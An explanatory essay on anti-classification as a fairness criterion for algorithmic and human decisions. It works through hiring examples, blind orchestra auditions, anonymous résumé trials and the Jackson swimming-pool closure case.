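# Anti-classification as a fairness criterion for algorithmic decisions

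## What anti-classification requires and what information it removes

Anti-classification is a fairness criterion that requires decisions about people not to depend on protected traits, which are characteristics such as race or sex that ought to play no part in the decision. Two people who are alike in every permitted respect must get the same decision, whatever their race or sex.

Anti-classification comes from American discrimination law. *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (Keswani and Celis, 2024) credits it with much of the progress against open discrimination in schools, jobs, housing and lending. The paper attributes anti-classification's popularity to its simplicity and to wide support for policies that promise to judge everyone on merit. Its main rival among legal scholars is anti-subordination, the view that law should work against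 the low standing of some groups even when that requires unequal treatment.

Computer scientists adopted the principle when banks, courts, hospitals and employers began to rely on statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, commit a crime, fall ill or do a job well. Testing such a model for fairness requires a definition precise enough to check. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sorts the popular definitions into three families. Anti-classification restricts what goes into the decision. Classification parity requires equal performance across groups, such as equal error rates. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, the political scientists Patty and Penn (2022) later discussed these definitions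 alongside the older economic theory of discrimination. They define an algorithm as any rule for making decisions about people, whether or not it involves a computer.

### Two definitions and four applicants

Patty and Penn work with an employer and a pool of job applicants. Four quantities describe each applicant:

- x, the permissible traits, which the employer may use: education, technical skills, a test result.
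- a, the protected trait: here, sex.
- y, which is 1 if the applicant is really qualified and 0 if not. The employer cannot see it.
- d, the decision: 1 to hire, 0 to reject.

The employer wants d to match y and has to guess y from what is visible. Patty and Penn state anti-classification as a condition on the people in the pool. For any two applicants i and j,

if xᵢ = xⱼ, then dᵢ = dⱼ.

Corbett-Davies and Goel state it as a condition on the decision rule, which they treat as a function of everything visible. In the notation used here,

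d(x, a) = d(x, a′) for every x and every pair of values a and a′.

Anti-classification requires the decision to stay the same if a protected trait, such as the applicant's sex, changes and the rest of the file does not. A rule is trait-aware if it takes the protected trait as an input and blind if it does not.

Take four applicants, a man and a woman who passed a test and a man and a woman who failed it.

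| Rule | Man, passed | Woman, passed | Man, failed | Woman, failed | Anti-classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire those who passed | hire | hire | reject | reject | satisfied |
| Hire men who passed | hire | reject | reject | reject | violated |
| Hire those who passed, and all women | hire | hire | reject | hire | violated |
| Hire those who failed | reject | reject | hire | hire | satisfied |

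Favouring women breaks the rule just as favouring men does. Xiang and Raji (2019) point out in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that American law has the same symmetry on race and sex, and white men brought several of its landmark cases. As the last row of the table shows, the criterion doesn't test whether a decision is sensible. Of the sixteen ways to assign "hire" or "reject" to these four people, four satisfy anti-classification: hiring those who passed, those who failed, everyone, or no one.

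The two definitions agree when all four applicants are in the pool, but they can disagree when the pool is smaller. Suppose only the man who passed and the woman who failed apply, and the employer hires only men. The man gets the job and the woman does not. Patty and Penn's condition holds because no two people in the pool share the same x. Corbett-Davies and Goel's condition fails because the employer would have rejected a woman who passed, had there been one. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, notes that a blind rule always treats people with the same x alike, but a rule that does this isn't necessarily blind, since there may be no two people with the same x.

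This matters more as files get longer. The pool has many matched pairs if x is one test result, but it may have none if x is a whole résumé, and then almost any conduct satisfies the pool version. The function version is the better test for anyone who can run the rule on altered files. An outsider who has only the record of past decisions has to use the pool version or a statistical approximation to it.

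### What the blind employer cannot know

Patty and Penn describe anti-classification as the fairness goal most clearly tied to process, because it limits the information a decision can respond to. One can establish that a rule is blind without knowing who was really qualified or how many women were hired. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass the test. An employer who hires everyone who passed fully satisfies anti-classification, even though this means hiring 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women.

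The cost of the restriction appears when the employer tries to estimate y. Someone who can see both x and a can use Pr(y = 1 | x, a), the share of qualified people among applicants of that sex with that file. Someone who sees only x has to use an average of these shares, weighted by how common each sex is among people with that file:

Pr(y = 1 | x) = Σₐ Pr(a | x) × Pr(y = 1 | x, a).

Let 42 of the 60 men who passed be qualified, which is 70 percent, and 36 of the 40 women, which is 90 percent. (The figures are invented. One might imagine a test that is harder on women than the job is.) The blind estimate for anyone who passed is then

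0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.78.

The 78 percent estimate is correct for the hundred people taken together, but it overstates the men's chances by 8 points and understates the women's by 12. With two groups, each group's error equals the other group's share of the people with that x, multiplied by the gap between the groups. Here the gap is 20 points, so the men's error is 0.4 × 20 and the women's is 0.6 × 20, and the smaller group has the larger error. In a later rewriting of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues make the same point in terms of calibration, saying that risk estimates that ignore group membership are typically miscalibrated. In this example, a score of 78 percent corresponds to an actual chance of 90 percent for a woman and 70 percent for a man.

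A wrong estimate changes the decision only if it puts the applicant on the wrong side of the bar, the lowest estimated probability of being qualified at which the employer will hire. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the bar from the costs and benefits of correct and incorrect decisions. If a bad hire costs three times what a good hire brings in, the employer breaks even when an applicant has a 75 percent chance of being qualified, so that is the bar. They show that using the same bar for everyone gives the best decision in each case when the estimates are accurate and the costs and benefits are the same for everyone.

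At a hiring threshold of 60 percent, the blind and trait-aware employers both hire all 100 people who passed, so the lost information makes no difference. At 75 percent, the trait-aware employer hires only the 40 women, 36 of whom are good hires. If each good hire gains the employer one unit and each bad hire loses it three, the total gain is 36 − 12 = 24 units. The blind employer estimates a 78 percent chance of a good hire for everyone, so it hires all 100 and gains 78 − 66 = 12. If each bad hire instead loses four units, the threshold rises to 80 percent. The trait-aware employer still hires the 40 women and gains 36 − 16 = 20, but the blind employer hires nobody, and 36 qualified women miss out on jobs that the trait-aware employer would have given them.

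The blended estimate sometimes helps the group it overrates and sometimes hurts the group it underrates, but it changes a decision only when the bar falls between the two groups' true figures. These results don't settle which employer behaved better. At a bar of 75 percent, the trait-aware employer turned away 42 qualified men because they were men, even though they had passed the same test as the women. A defender of anti-classification would say that the rule exists to prevent this wrong and that twelve units of profit do not excuse it.

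### When removing the trait costs nothing

Since the error is the other group's share times the gap, it vanishes if either factor is zero.

The gap is zero when the protected trait adds no information about y beyond what the permissible traits provide. If men and women who pass are equally likely to be qualified, the employer loses nothing by not knowing an applicant's sex, even if sex predicts skill in the applicant pool as a whole. Patty and Penn give the example of a trait that correlates with skill only because it correlates with education, so the link disappears once education is known. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that a trait with no predictive power of its own can safely be excluded, and note that with enough data, one could then build an accurate model for everybody from the records of white men alone.

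When x reveals the protected trait, the other group's share is zero. Suppose an application form doesn't ask for sex but does record "Mr" or "Ms". Everyone with the same file is then of the same sex, so the average has only one term. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) state the general case in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* If some function g recovers the trait from x, so that a = g(x), then for any trait-aware rule f(x, a) there is a rule f(x, g(x)) that never takes a as an input and decides every case the same way. "Hire men who passed" becomes "hire those who passed and whose form has Mr on it". Lipton and colleagues think the new rule should be no less legally suspect than the original.

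An employer loses no useful information by deleting a trait that adds nothing to the prediction, or one that can be inferred from the rest of the file. Deletion removes an opening for prejudice only in the first case, because in the second the trait is still available indirectly. If a model without the trait performs as well as one with it, that is therefore weak evidence that removing the trait has achieved anything. One also has to check how well the remaining data predict the trait.

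Most real data fall between these two cases. A proxy is a permissible trait that carries information about a protected one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the usual example of a home address in a place where ethnic groups live apart. A learning algorithm may rely heavily on proxies. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) cites a proof by Divol and Gaucher that when a predictor must meet an exact fairness constraint without access to the protected trait, the best one implicitly infers that trait from the remaining features. The paper treats prediction with access to the trait as the special case in which the features completely determine it.

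Both definitions assume that a person's description can be split into a protected part and a permissible part. Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports, deny that this is possible for traits such as sex. If being a man in a given society consists partly in being the sort of person whom others steer towards mathematics, then a model that rewards a mathematics degree already takes sex into account, even if sex is not one of its inputs. Naftali Weinberger replies that one can still study discrimination by looking at the signals of sex or race that a decision-maker reacts to. The formal rule fits Weinberger's view by construction, because it counts only the recorded trait. On Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's view, the rule restricts the use of the recorded label but not of sex itself.

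A medical example shows that the loss can be small in practice. The UTICalc calculator helps doctors decide whether to use a catheter to collect urine from a feverish child under two to test for a urinary tract infection. The 2018 version used race as one of five predictors. Its developers found in 2020 that removing race hardly changed the number of infections diagnosed, and in 2022 they replaced it with the duration of the fever and any history of urinary tract infection. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* by assigning values to the children's possible outcomes. Expected utility fell from 0.9504 to 0.9499, a difference well within statistical noise.

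Although the average did not change, the recommendation changed for 77 of the 292 children. Among Black children, 27 went from no catheter to a catheter and 7 went the other way. Among the other children, 8 went from no catheter to a catheter and 35 went the other way. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing race, because two new predictors were added at the same time. It does suggest that one way to limit what is lost by excluding a protected trait is to look for the facts it stood in for.

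### Four kinds of discrimination

Economists classify discrimination by the decision-maker's reasons. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse, as if one disliked dealing with its members, even though this works against one's own stated goal. For example, an employer rejects a woman who would have been among the best hires because he would rather not work with women. Statistical discrimination means using group membership to predict something relevant that one cannot observe directly. For example, an employer who has no feelings about either sex, but requires a 75 percent chance that an applicant is qualified, rejects every man who passed because only 70 percent of such men are qualified. Hinsch explains in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that statistical discrimination requires neither hostility nor error, since the employer has a legitimate interest in how applicants will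 perform and uses the available evidence. Patty and Penn add that it may do just as much harm as taste-based discrimination.

Anti-classification rules out the explicit form of both taste-based and statistical discrimination, since the employer may not act on sex for any reason. Patty and Penn attribute much of the criterion's appeal to its protection against taste-based discrimination. The ban on statistical discrimination is harder to defend on grounds of efficiency, because the protected trait does help predict outcomes. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most legal contexts forbid using race or sex to predict things like loan repayment, and most people find the practice morally troubling, even though the predictions are often accurate.

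Gary Becker, the economist who introduced the concept of taste-based discrimination, also applied it to deciders who pass over good candidates merely because they do not know how good they are. Corbett-Davies and Goel follow his usage, though they note that some later economists require intent. Under Becker's definition, the blind employer with a bar of 80 percent, who forgoes 36 qualified women at his own expense, is practising taste-based discrimination. That is a strained description of someone who has tried hard to be fair, but it draws attention to the result for the women, which is the same whatever he intended.

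Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected trait, as when an employer requires a test score of 70 from men and 80 from women. Disparate impact means a worse result for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. For example, an employer hires everyone who passes a test, and 60 percent of the men pass but only 40 percent of the women. In US law, disparate impact is unlawful only where it is unjustified and a statute covers it, as in employment and housing. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement shut out most Black employees and had little to do with job performance, so the Court held it illegal regardless of the company's motives. The same disparity would have been lawful if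 the diploma had been necessary for the work.

Computer scientists often use "disparate treatment" to describe any algorithm that takes a protected trait as an input. Xiang and Raji object that the legal question is whether a person acted with discriminatory intent, which an algorithm doesn't have. The legal term also covers deliberate discrimination by proxy, such as literacy tests for voters, an example given by Lipton and colleagues. An employer who sorts applicants by "Mr" and "Ms" to keep women out therefore breaks the law, even though the sorting meets the formal definition of anti-classification.

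### Other names, and other uses of the trait

The criterion has several names, and the most common in computer science is "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use protected attributes, and adds that the idea began as a baseline for comparison. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) repeats that definition almost word for word. Corbett-Davies and colleagues switched to "blinding" in their rewritten paper. They also let d be a probability there, so that a lottery counts as a decision rule. Lipton and colleagues use "treatment parity" to keep the technical condition separate from the legal one. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) contrasts "attribute-blind" with "attribute-aware" classifiers.

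Papers can use the same term for different things, so readers have to check the formulas. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, a survey by Bian and You (2025), defines "disparate treatment" as the distance between a group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate. The employer who hired everyone who passed took 60 percent of the men, 40 percent of the women and 50 percent of applicants overall. By this definition, the employer has a "disparate treatment" of 10 percentage points despite never having looked at anyone's sex. Even Corbett-Davies and Goel describe anti-classification in their introduction as a ban on protected traits and their proxies, but their equation covers only the traits. They mention stronger versions that also cover indirect influence, and set them aside.

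Both definitions apply only at the moment of decision, so they allow any use of the protected trait while building the rule or checking it afterwards. Lipton and colleagues studied a family of methods that use the trait during training to help bring the two groups' hiring rates closer together. The finished model never receives the trait, so it is blind by definition.

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to an employer who had always hired on work experience alone. The women had 5 years of experience on average and the men 11, so a model trained on the employer's past decisions selected far more men. The simulation also included hair length, which had no bearing on the job but differed between the sexes. A model trained to even out the hiring rates without using sex at the point of decision gave higher scores for long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary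 model would have selected, and selected some long-haired men. The model still satisfied anti-classification, because two applicants with the same experience and hair length always got the same decision. The researchers also prove that, for any given pair of hiring rates, setting a separate threshold for each sex is at least as accurate as a method of this kind.

It is hard to check a finished rule for discrimination without data on the protected trait. An employer who never records sex cannot discover that the test passes 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, or that the women who pass are stronger candidates than the men who pass. Xiang and Raji consider it mathematically proven that measuring discrimination requires protected data, but think it is still hard to convince lawyers of this. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared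 models trained with and without race on emergency patients, and found that including race could lead a model to underestimate the chance of admission for some groups. The paper suggests that race may be better suited to auditing such a model than to making its predictions.

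## Job applications with the name removed: how the rule works against prejudice

The simplest way to apply anti-classification to hiring is to remove the applicant's name from the file, along with anything else that explicitly reveals sex or race. How well this protects against taste-based discrimination depends on what prejudiced employers do when they can no longer see an applicant's sex or race. Gary Becker's economics offers a way to predict this.

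### Becker's prejudiced employer

Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957, expanded 1971) assumes that some employers, workers or customers have a "taste" for avoiding women or members of another race. The Open University's *Economics explains discrimination in the labour market* notes that the theory never explains why they have this taste. The theory treats the taste as a cost like any other, so prejudice costs an employer money. In an example from Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination*, a firm that refuses to hire Black staff has to pay more for white staff, so Black workers earn less and the firm spends more.

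Suppose a qualified hire is worth 1 to an employer and an unqualified hire costs him 2. An applicant who has a probability p of being qualified is then worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2.

Since 3p − 2 is positive when p is above 2/3, the employer hires a man only if his chance of being qualified is above 2/3. If he dislikes working with women, and this lowers his payoff by 0.5 for each woman he hires, he hires a woman only if 3p − 2 is at least 0.5, which means p must be at least about 0.83. He therefore rejects a woman with an 80 percent chance of being qualified but hires a man with a 70 percent chance.

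Next, someone removes the names. Half the applicants at every score are women, and a given score means the same for both sexes. The employer can't tell which files belong to women, but he knows that half of them do, so every hire carries an expected distaste of 0.25. He hires when 3p − 2 is at least 0.25, and his bar is 0.75 for everybody. More generally, if k is the distaste and w is the share of women among people with a given file,

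bar = (2 + w × k) / 3.

To see who gains and who loses, let ten men and ten women apply at each of four probabilities: 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

| Employer | Bar for men | Bar for women | Men hired | Women hired | Profit | Profit minus distaste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprejudiced | 0.67 | 0.67 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Prejudiced, names shown | 0.67 | 0.83 | 30 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| Prejudiced, names hidden | 0.75 | 0.75 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 12 |

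With the names hidden, the employer hires the ten women at 0.80. The employer still rejects the ten women at 0.70, whom an unprejudiced employer would have hired, and now rejects the ten men at 0.70 as well. This removes the difference between the groups, but the employer is still prejudiced, and that prejudice now raises the hiring threshold for men too.

Profit rises from 19 to 22 because the employer replaces ten men worth 0.1 each with ten women worth 0.4 each. This increase depends on the mix of applicants. With fifty people of each sex at 0.70 instead of ten, he would lose 5 units on the men and gain only 4 on the women. When he counts his distaste as well as profit, he is worse off in both cases, so he has no reason to hide the names unless someone makes him.

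A legal rule can protect women from customers' prejudice where competition would not. Prejudiced firms earn less, so competition may discourage their prejudice, but the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* points out that the market does not discipline customers in this way. If the 0.5 is money the employer loses because his customers dislike dealing with women, the last column of the table is his actual profit. Hiding names then costs him 2 units, and a rival who keeps reading them will earn more.

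The bar depends heavily on w. If a résumé mentions a women's college, w is 1 for that file and the bar goes back to 0.83, even with the name removed. Such proxies are a bigger problem when a language model does the screening. If the employer's distaste is greater than 2, the common bar in the example rises above 1 and the employer hires nobody, much as Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public pools to everyone rather than integrate them.

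### Auditions behind a screen

Orchestras come close to the conditions of this example. An audition jury hears the candidate do the work itself, so the candidate's sex should add little to what the jury already knows. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) also checked whether women in American orchestras took more leave or left sooner than men. They found that women took 0.067 leaves of absence a year and men 0.061, a difference well within chance, and that women stayed about as long. An orchestra that preferred men therefore had no sound statistical reason to do so.

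Many conductors preferred men. Until about 1980, none of the five highest-ranked American orchestras had more than 12 percent women. Zubin Mehta, who conducted in Los Angeles and then New York, reportedly said that he didn't think women should be in an orchestra, although about 45 percent of the players the New York Philharmonic hired while he was there were women.

The Boston Symphony put a screen between auditioning players and the jury in 1952, and most other leading orchestras followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Candidates were identified by number and played short set pieces. Some orchestras rolled out a carpet so that the jury couldn't recognize a woman by the sound of her shoes. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask her to take off her shoes and make the sound of footsteps himself.

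Goldin and Rouse collected the audition records of eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds from the late 1950s to 1995. In a simple comparison, women did slightly worse relative to men when a screen was used, the opposite of the expected result. They suspected that the screen had encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players, though they could not show this directly. They therefore looked at musicians who had played the same kind of round both with and without a screen. The table gives the percentage who got through.

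| Round | Women, no screen | Women, screen | Men, no screen | Men, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 19.3 | 28.6 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Semifinal | 56.8 | 38.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 |
| Final | 8.7 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 |

When the screen was used, women did better in the preliminary and final rounds but much worse in the semifinal. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries who wanted more women in the final could favour them in the semifinal only when the candidates were visible. This is plausible, but it implies that the screen removed a preference for women in the semifinal and a preference for men in the other rounds.

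The percentages are based on small numbers. Those for the final work out to four successes in 17 attempts for women behind a screen and two in 23 without one. After adjusting for year, instrument and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimate that the screen raised a woman's chances relative to a man's by 11 percentage points in the preliminary and 33 in the final, and lowered them by 24 in the semifinal. The standard errors, which measure how much such estimates typically vary by chance, are 7, 18 and 13 points respectively. By convention, an estimate should be about two standard errors from zero before anyone relies on it. None of the three meets that standard, and the evidence that the screen hurt women in the semifinal is about as strong as the evidence that it helped them in the other two rounds.

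The screen raised a woman's chance of winning a job from the whole audition by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a standard error slightly larger than that. Goldin and Rouse also used the membership lists of eleven orchestras, which hired 1,128 new players between 1970 and 1996. In these data, the screen raised the probability that a new player was a woman by an estimated 7.5 percentage points, compared with an average probability of about 30 percent. This estimate is also imprecise. If it is correct, the screen would account for 30 percent of the rise in women's share of new hires, from a tenth before 1970 to about a third in the 1990s.

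The study became famous for a different number, its conclusion that the screen raises a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent. In 2019, Pallesen stressed in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that the results on actual hiring are not statistically significant. The same year, the statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in *Reason*, had trouble finding the 50 percent anywhere in the study and objected to making "a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large". The figure most likely comes from the preliminary round, where women's rate of advancing rose from 19.3 to 28.6 percent, an increase of 48 percent.

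Gelman says the original paper was open about its limits, in a passage quoted by Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019). The paper's abstract does mention both the large standard errors and the result in the opposite direction. The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) defends the study by arguing that it differs from the laboratory findings that had recently been discredited, since orchestras really do hold auditions behind screens. That is a fair point about realism, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise. The records suggest that screens helped women, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

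Later work strengthens the general claim. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, report that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after they introduced blind auditions. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, gathered records of 322 competitions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They compared how men and women did in screened and open rounds, and tested whether the difference varied with how many women usually play the instrument. They kept only later rounds whose candidates had passed a screened round, to avoid counting an earlier jury's bias twice, which left 1,339 performances.

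When the jury could see the players, it tended to favour whichever sex is more common on the instrument, an effect significant at the 1 percent level. The fitted model implies that where 10 percent of an instrument's players are women, a woman's odds of passing were about half a man's in an open round and one and a half times a man's behind a screen. Where 75 percent are women, the model puts her odds at about twice a man's in an open round and about half a man's behind a screen.

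Equal treatment behind the screen thus did not produce equal pass rates. Parodi and colleagues attribute this to girls meeting more discouragement than boys when they take up the trombone, so that those who persist tend to be very good. The same juries also underrated male flautists, so their prejudice looks more like a mistaken idea of what a good player is like than a simple dislike of women. A screen works against both that mistake and the distaste Becker describes, provided the jury can hear what it needs.

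### Résumés without names

An employer learns much less from a résumé than from an audition. They have to guess what a school, a job title or a year out of work indicates about someone they have never seen work, and the answer may differ between groups.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service removed identifying details from résumés. Firms with vacancies could choose whether to take part. The researchers randomly assigned those that agreed to receive either anonymous résumés or ordinary ones with names. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

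Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations, one of which is self-selection. Becker's employer would have declined the invitation because, by his own reckoning, he loses when names are hidden. The firms that accepted may have been unprejudiced, or may even have favoured minority applicants, which they could no longer do without names to identify them. In the formula, favour is a negative distaste. With k at −0.5, the bar for the favoured group is 0.50 when names are visible. If half the applicants at every score belong to that group, the bar becomes 0.58 for everyone when names are hidden.

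The other explanation needs no favouritism. Employers who know that an applicant belongs to a minority may read a bad sign on the résumé more leniently. Take a year out of work, and keep the bar at 2/3. Suppose that 50 percent of majority applicants with such a gap are qualified, but 70 percent of minority applicants, because prejudice elsewhere has kept good people out of work. (The figures are invented.) With names, the employer rejects the majority applicants with a gap and interviews the minority ones. Without names, if a fifth of the people with a gap belong to the minority, his estimate for all of them is

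0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54,

and he rejects everyone. The minority applicants lose their interviews, and the majority applicants, who weren't getting any, are no better off.

The two explanations have different policy implications. If self-selection accounts for the result, a compulsory scheme could still help, because it would reach the prejudiced firms that stayed out of the trial. If employers had been making fair allowances, a compulsory scheme would extend the harm to more firms. A trial among volunteers can't show what would happen at the firms that refused, which are the rule's main targets.

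*Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment in the Australian public service. Women made up 59 percent of the service's staff in 2016 but only 43 percent of its most senior officers, and several agencies had begun to experiment with hiding names. More than 2,100 officials from 14 agencies each read 16 invented CVs for a senior post and picked five for a shortlist. One group saw numbers instead of names. Two other groups saw names, but the candidates' sexes were swapped between the groups, so Gary Richards in one was Wendy Richards in the other. Three of the names suggested a minority background, and a ticked box marked another candidate as Indigenous.

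The officials favoured women. Compared with the numbered version, a woman's name made a CV 2.9 percent more likely to be shortlisted, and a man's name made it 3.2 percent less likely. Both effects are statistically significant but small. Each official shortlisted five of the 16 candidates, so the average chance was 31 percent, and a relative change of 3 percent moves it by about one percentage point. Minority men's names raised the chances by 5.8 percent and minority women's by 8.6 percent. The largest effect for a single candidate was 22.2 percent, for the Indigenous woman, the only individual minority candidate for whom the difference was statistically significant.

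The results varied considerably among reviewers. Male reviewers favoured minority candidates more than female reviewers did, and human resources staff were 41.4 percent more likely to shortlist minority women when they could identify them. Reviewers in some agencies showed no noticeable preference. These subgroup figures are less reliable because they are based on fewer people, but they support the practical conclusion of Hiscox and colleagues that the effect of hiding names depends on reviewers' existing preferences, and that some agencies might still have reason to hide them.

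The obvious weakness is that the study involved no real hiring. The officials knew that they were taking part in a study, and favouring a woman on an invented shortlist had no real consequences. Hiscox and colleagues excluded the few who seemed to have guessed the study's purpose and got the same result. They also surveyed other officials and found similar attitudes to diversity, which makes it less likely that the volunteers were unusual. Neither check shows what the same people would do with a real vacancy. In an earlier Australian study, which they cite, researchers sent made-up CVs to real employers advertising entry-level jobs and found discrimination against ethnic minorities.

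Hiscox and colleagues present their result as a warning because hiding names would have put fewer women and minority candidates on the shortlist. Under anti-classification, however, the numbered CVs worked as they should, since the rule forbids favouring either sex. Whether the trial counts against the rule depends on whether the goal is impartial shortlists or more women on them. Many employers who adopt anonymous applications expect both.

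Success stories from single employers are harder to interpret. According to SBS's *"Blind recruitment" trial leads to more female employees*, the Australian Bureau of Statistics hid applicants' details from its selection panel when women held only 21 percent of its most senior posts, and ended up with more women. Without a comparison group, no one can tell how many women the panel would have chosen if it had seen the names. Running such a scheme also takes care. In a pilot described in Apolitical's *Australia tried 3 fixes to take bias out of hiring*, applicants who had to retype their details into an anonymous form wrote "See resume" instead.

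Rinne (2014), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of the trials up to then, warns that hiding names may only postpone discrimination to the interview. For example, if interviews cost Becker's employer nothing, he can invite everyone above 2/3, see who is a woman, and then apply his old bars of 0.67 for men and 0.83 for women. He then hires the same 30 men and 10 women as before. Anonymity helps more when interviews are expensive, or when meeting a good candidate changes his mind. Rinne does list higher rates of job offers for minority candidates among the possible benefits. Orchestra auditions have the same weakness, since only 17 percent of the finals in Goldin and Rouse's records took place behind a screen.

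### The moral case for not looking

The trials measure who gets through, but someone might favour the rule even where it doesn't change that, because of how it makes employers treat people. The strength of that case depends on what makes discrimination wrong. Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the basic wrong is disrespect, a failure to give someone the weight that any person is due. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), holds that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people, or treat them as less than equals, whatever the decision-maker's motive.

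Becker's employer is an easy case for Eidelson because he counts a woman's presence as a loss. Hiding the names prevents him from holding that against any particular woman. Critics can answer that his contempt has only changed form, since it still leads him to raise the bar to 0.75, which keeps women at 0.70 out of work. Hellman's theory leads to the further objection that the rule forbids too much. An Australian official who gave an Indigenous candidate some extra credit was hardly treating anyone as an inferior, yet she broke the rule just as Becker's employer did. Defenders might reply that a ban with exceptions for well-meant distinctions would leave each employer to judge whether his own intentions were good.

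A more practical argument for the rule is that outsiders can check it. Motives are hard to prove, but anyone can see whether a file had a name on it, or send in the same CV under the names Gary and Wendy. American constitutional law relies on a similar idea. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the Constitution forbids officials to act with a discriminatory purpose, and courts treat any government decision explicitly based on race or sex as suspect, so the classification serves as a warning sign of a discriminatory motive. But hiring rates are just as easy to check, so this argument alone is no reason to prefer blindness to a rule about results. It also supports blindness only as a precaution, because a warning sign can be false, and courts sometimes accept a classification when the government shows a strong enough reason for it.

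The argument with the widest appeal is that nobody should rank people by group, even accurately. A man who has passed the test may resent losing the job because other men who passed it did badly, since he had no part in their failures. But an employer who doesn't know applicants' groups also judges each of them by other people's records, because the employer trusts a test score based on how others with that score, whatever their group, have performed.

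Eidelson's account supports part of the argument. On his view, an employer can use statistics and still treat people as individuals, provided he gives proper weight to what they have made of their own lives. Test results and job histories usually reflect a person's own efforts, while sex does not, which is a reason to prefer the résumé to the group average. But the same principle can count against hiding the name. A minority applicant with a year out of work may have spent that year applying to employers who would not hire her, and a reader who doesn't know who she is will take the gap as a sign that she made little effort.

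## Jackson's closed swimming pools: how treating everyone the same satisfies the rule

Anti-classification requires equal treatment but sets no standard for how good that treatment must be. An authority that has been favouring one group can therefore comply by refusing everybody. Jackson, Mississippi, did this in 1963 by closing its public swimming pools, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the closure 5–4 in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

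### The closure and the judgment

Jackson had about 100,000 white and 50,000 Black residents. In 1962 it ran five public pools, four for whites and one for Black swimmers. Three Black residents sued, and a federal court declared that they had a right to use the city's recreational facilities without segregation. Jackson eventually opened its parks, golf courses, auditoriums and zoo to everyone, but it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the YMCA owned and went on running for whites only.

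Black residents went back to court to have the pools reopened. City officials swore that they could not run integrated pools safely or economically. The trial judge accepted this, and the appeals court upheld his decision by seven votes to six, in an opinion by Judge Rives.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court majority, pointed out that no law required Jackson to have swimming pools. The city had closed its pools to everyone, rather than admitting only whites or keeping separate pools for Black and white swimmers, and he found "no state action affecting blacks differently from whites".

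The plaintiffs also argued that the council had closed the pools to avoid integration. Justice Black conceded that some evidence supported this, but he found substantial evidence for the official reasons too. He argued that courts can seldom tell which motive moved a group of legislators, and that striking the measure down for its motive would be futile because the council could pass it again for better reasons. In 1964 the Court had ruled against Prince Edward County, Virginia, which had closed its public schools while county and state money paid for private schools that took only white children. Black distinguished that case because nothing in the record showed that Jackson was paying for the YMCA's pool.

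Justice Byron White's dissent drew on evidence in the record. Nine days after the first court ruling, a local newspaper quoted the mayor, Allen Thompson, as saying "we are not going to have any intermingling". A year later, when the pools failed to open for the summer, the mayor blamed "minor water difficulty", a problem that the city's sworn statements never mentioned. Under segregation, the city had accepted a combined loss of about $11,700 a year on three of the pools so that it could charge swimmers only 10 or 20 cents. White concluded that the council had closed the pools because of the order to integrate, and had thereby declared Black people unfit to swim with whites. On his account, residents of both races lost their pools, but Black residents also bore the insult and learned that suing the city over segregation could lead it to close the facility they were suing about.

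Justice William Douglas, also dissenting, would have forbidden a city to abolish a service in order to keep the races apart. He added that the closure probably hurt the poor more than the rich, who had other places to swim.

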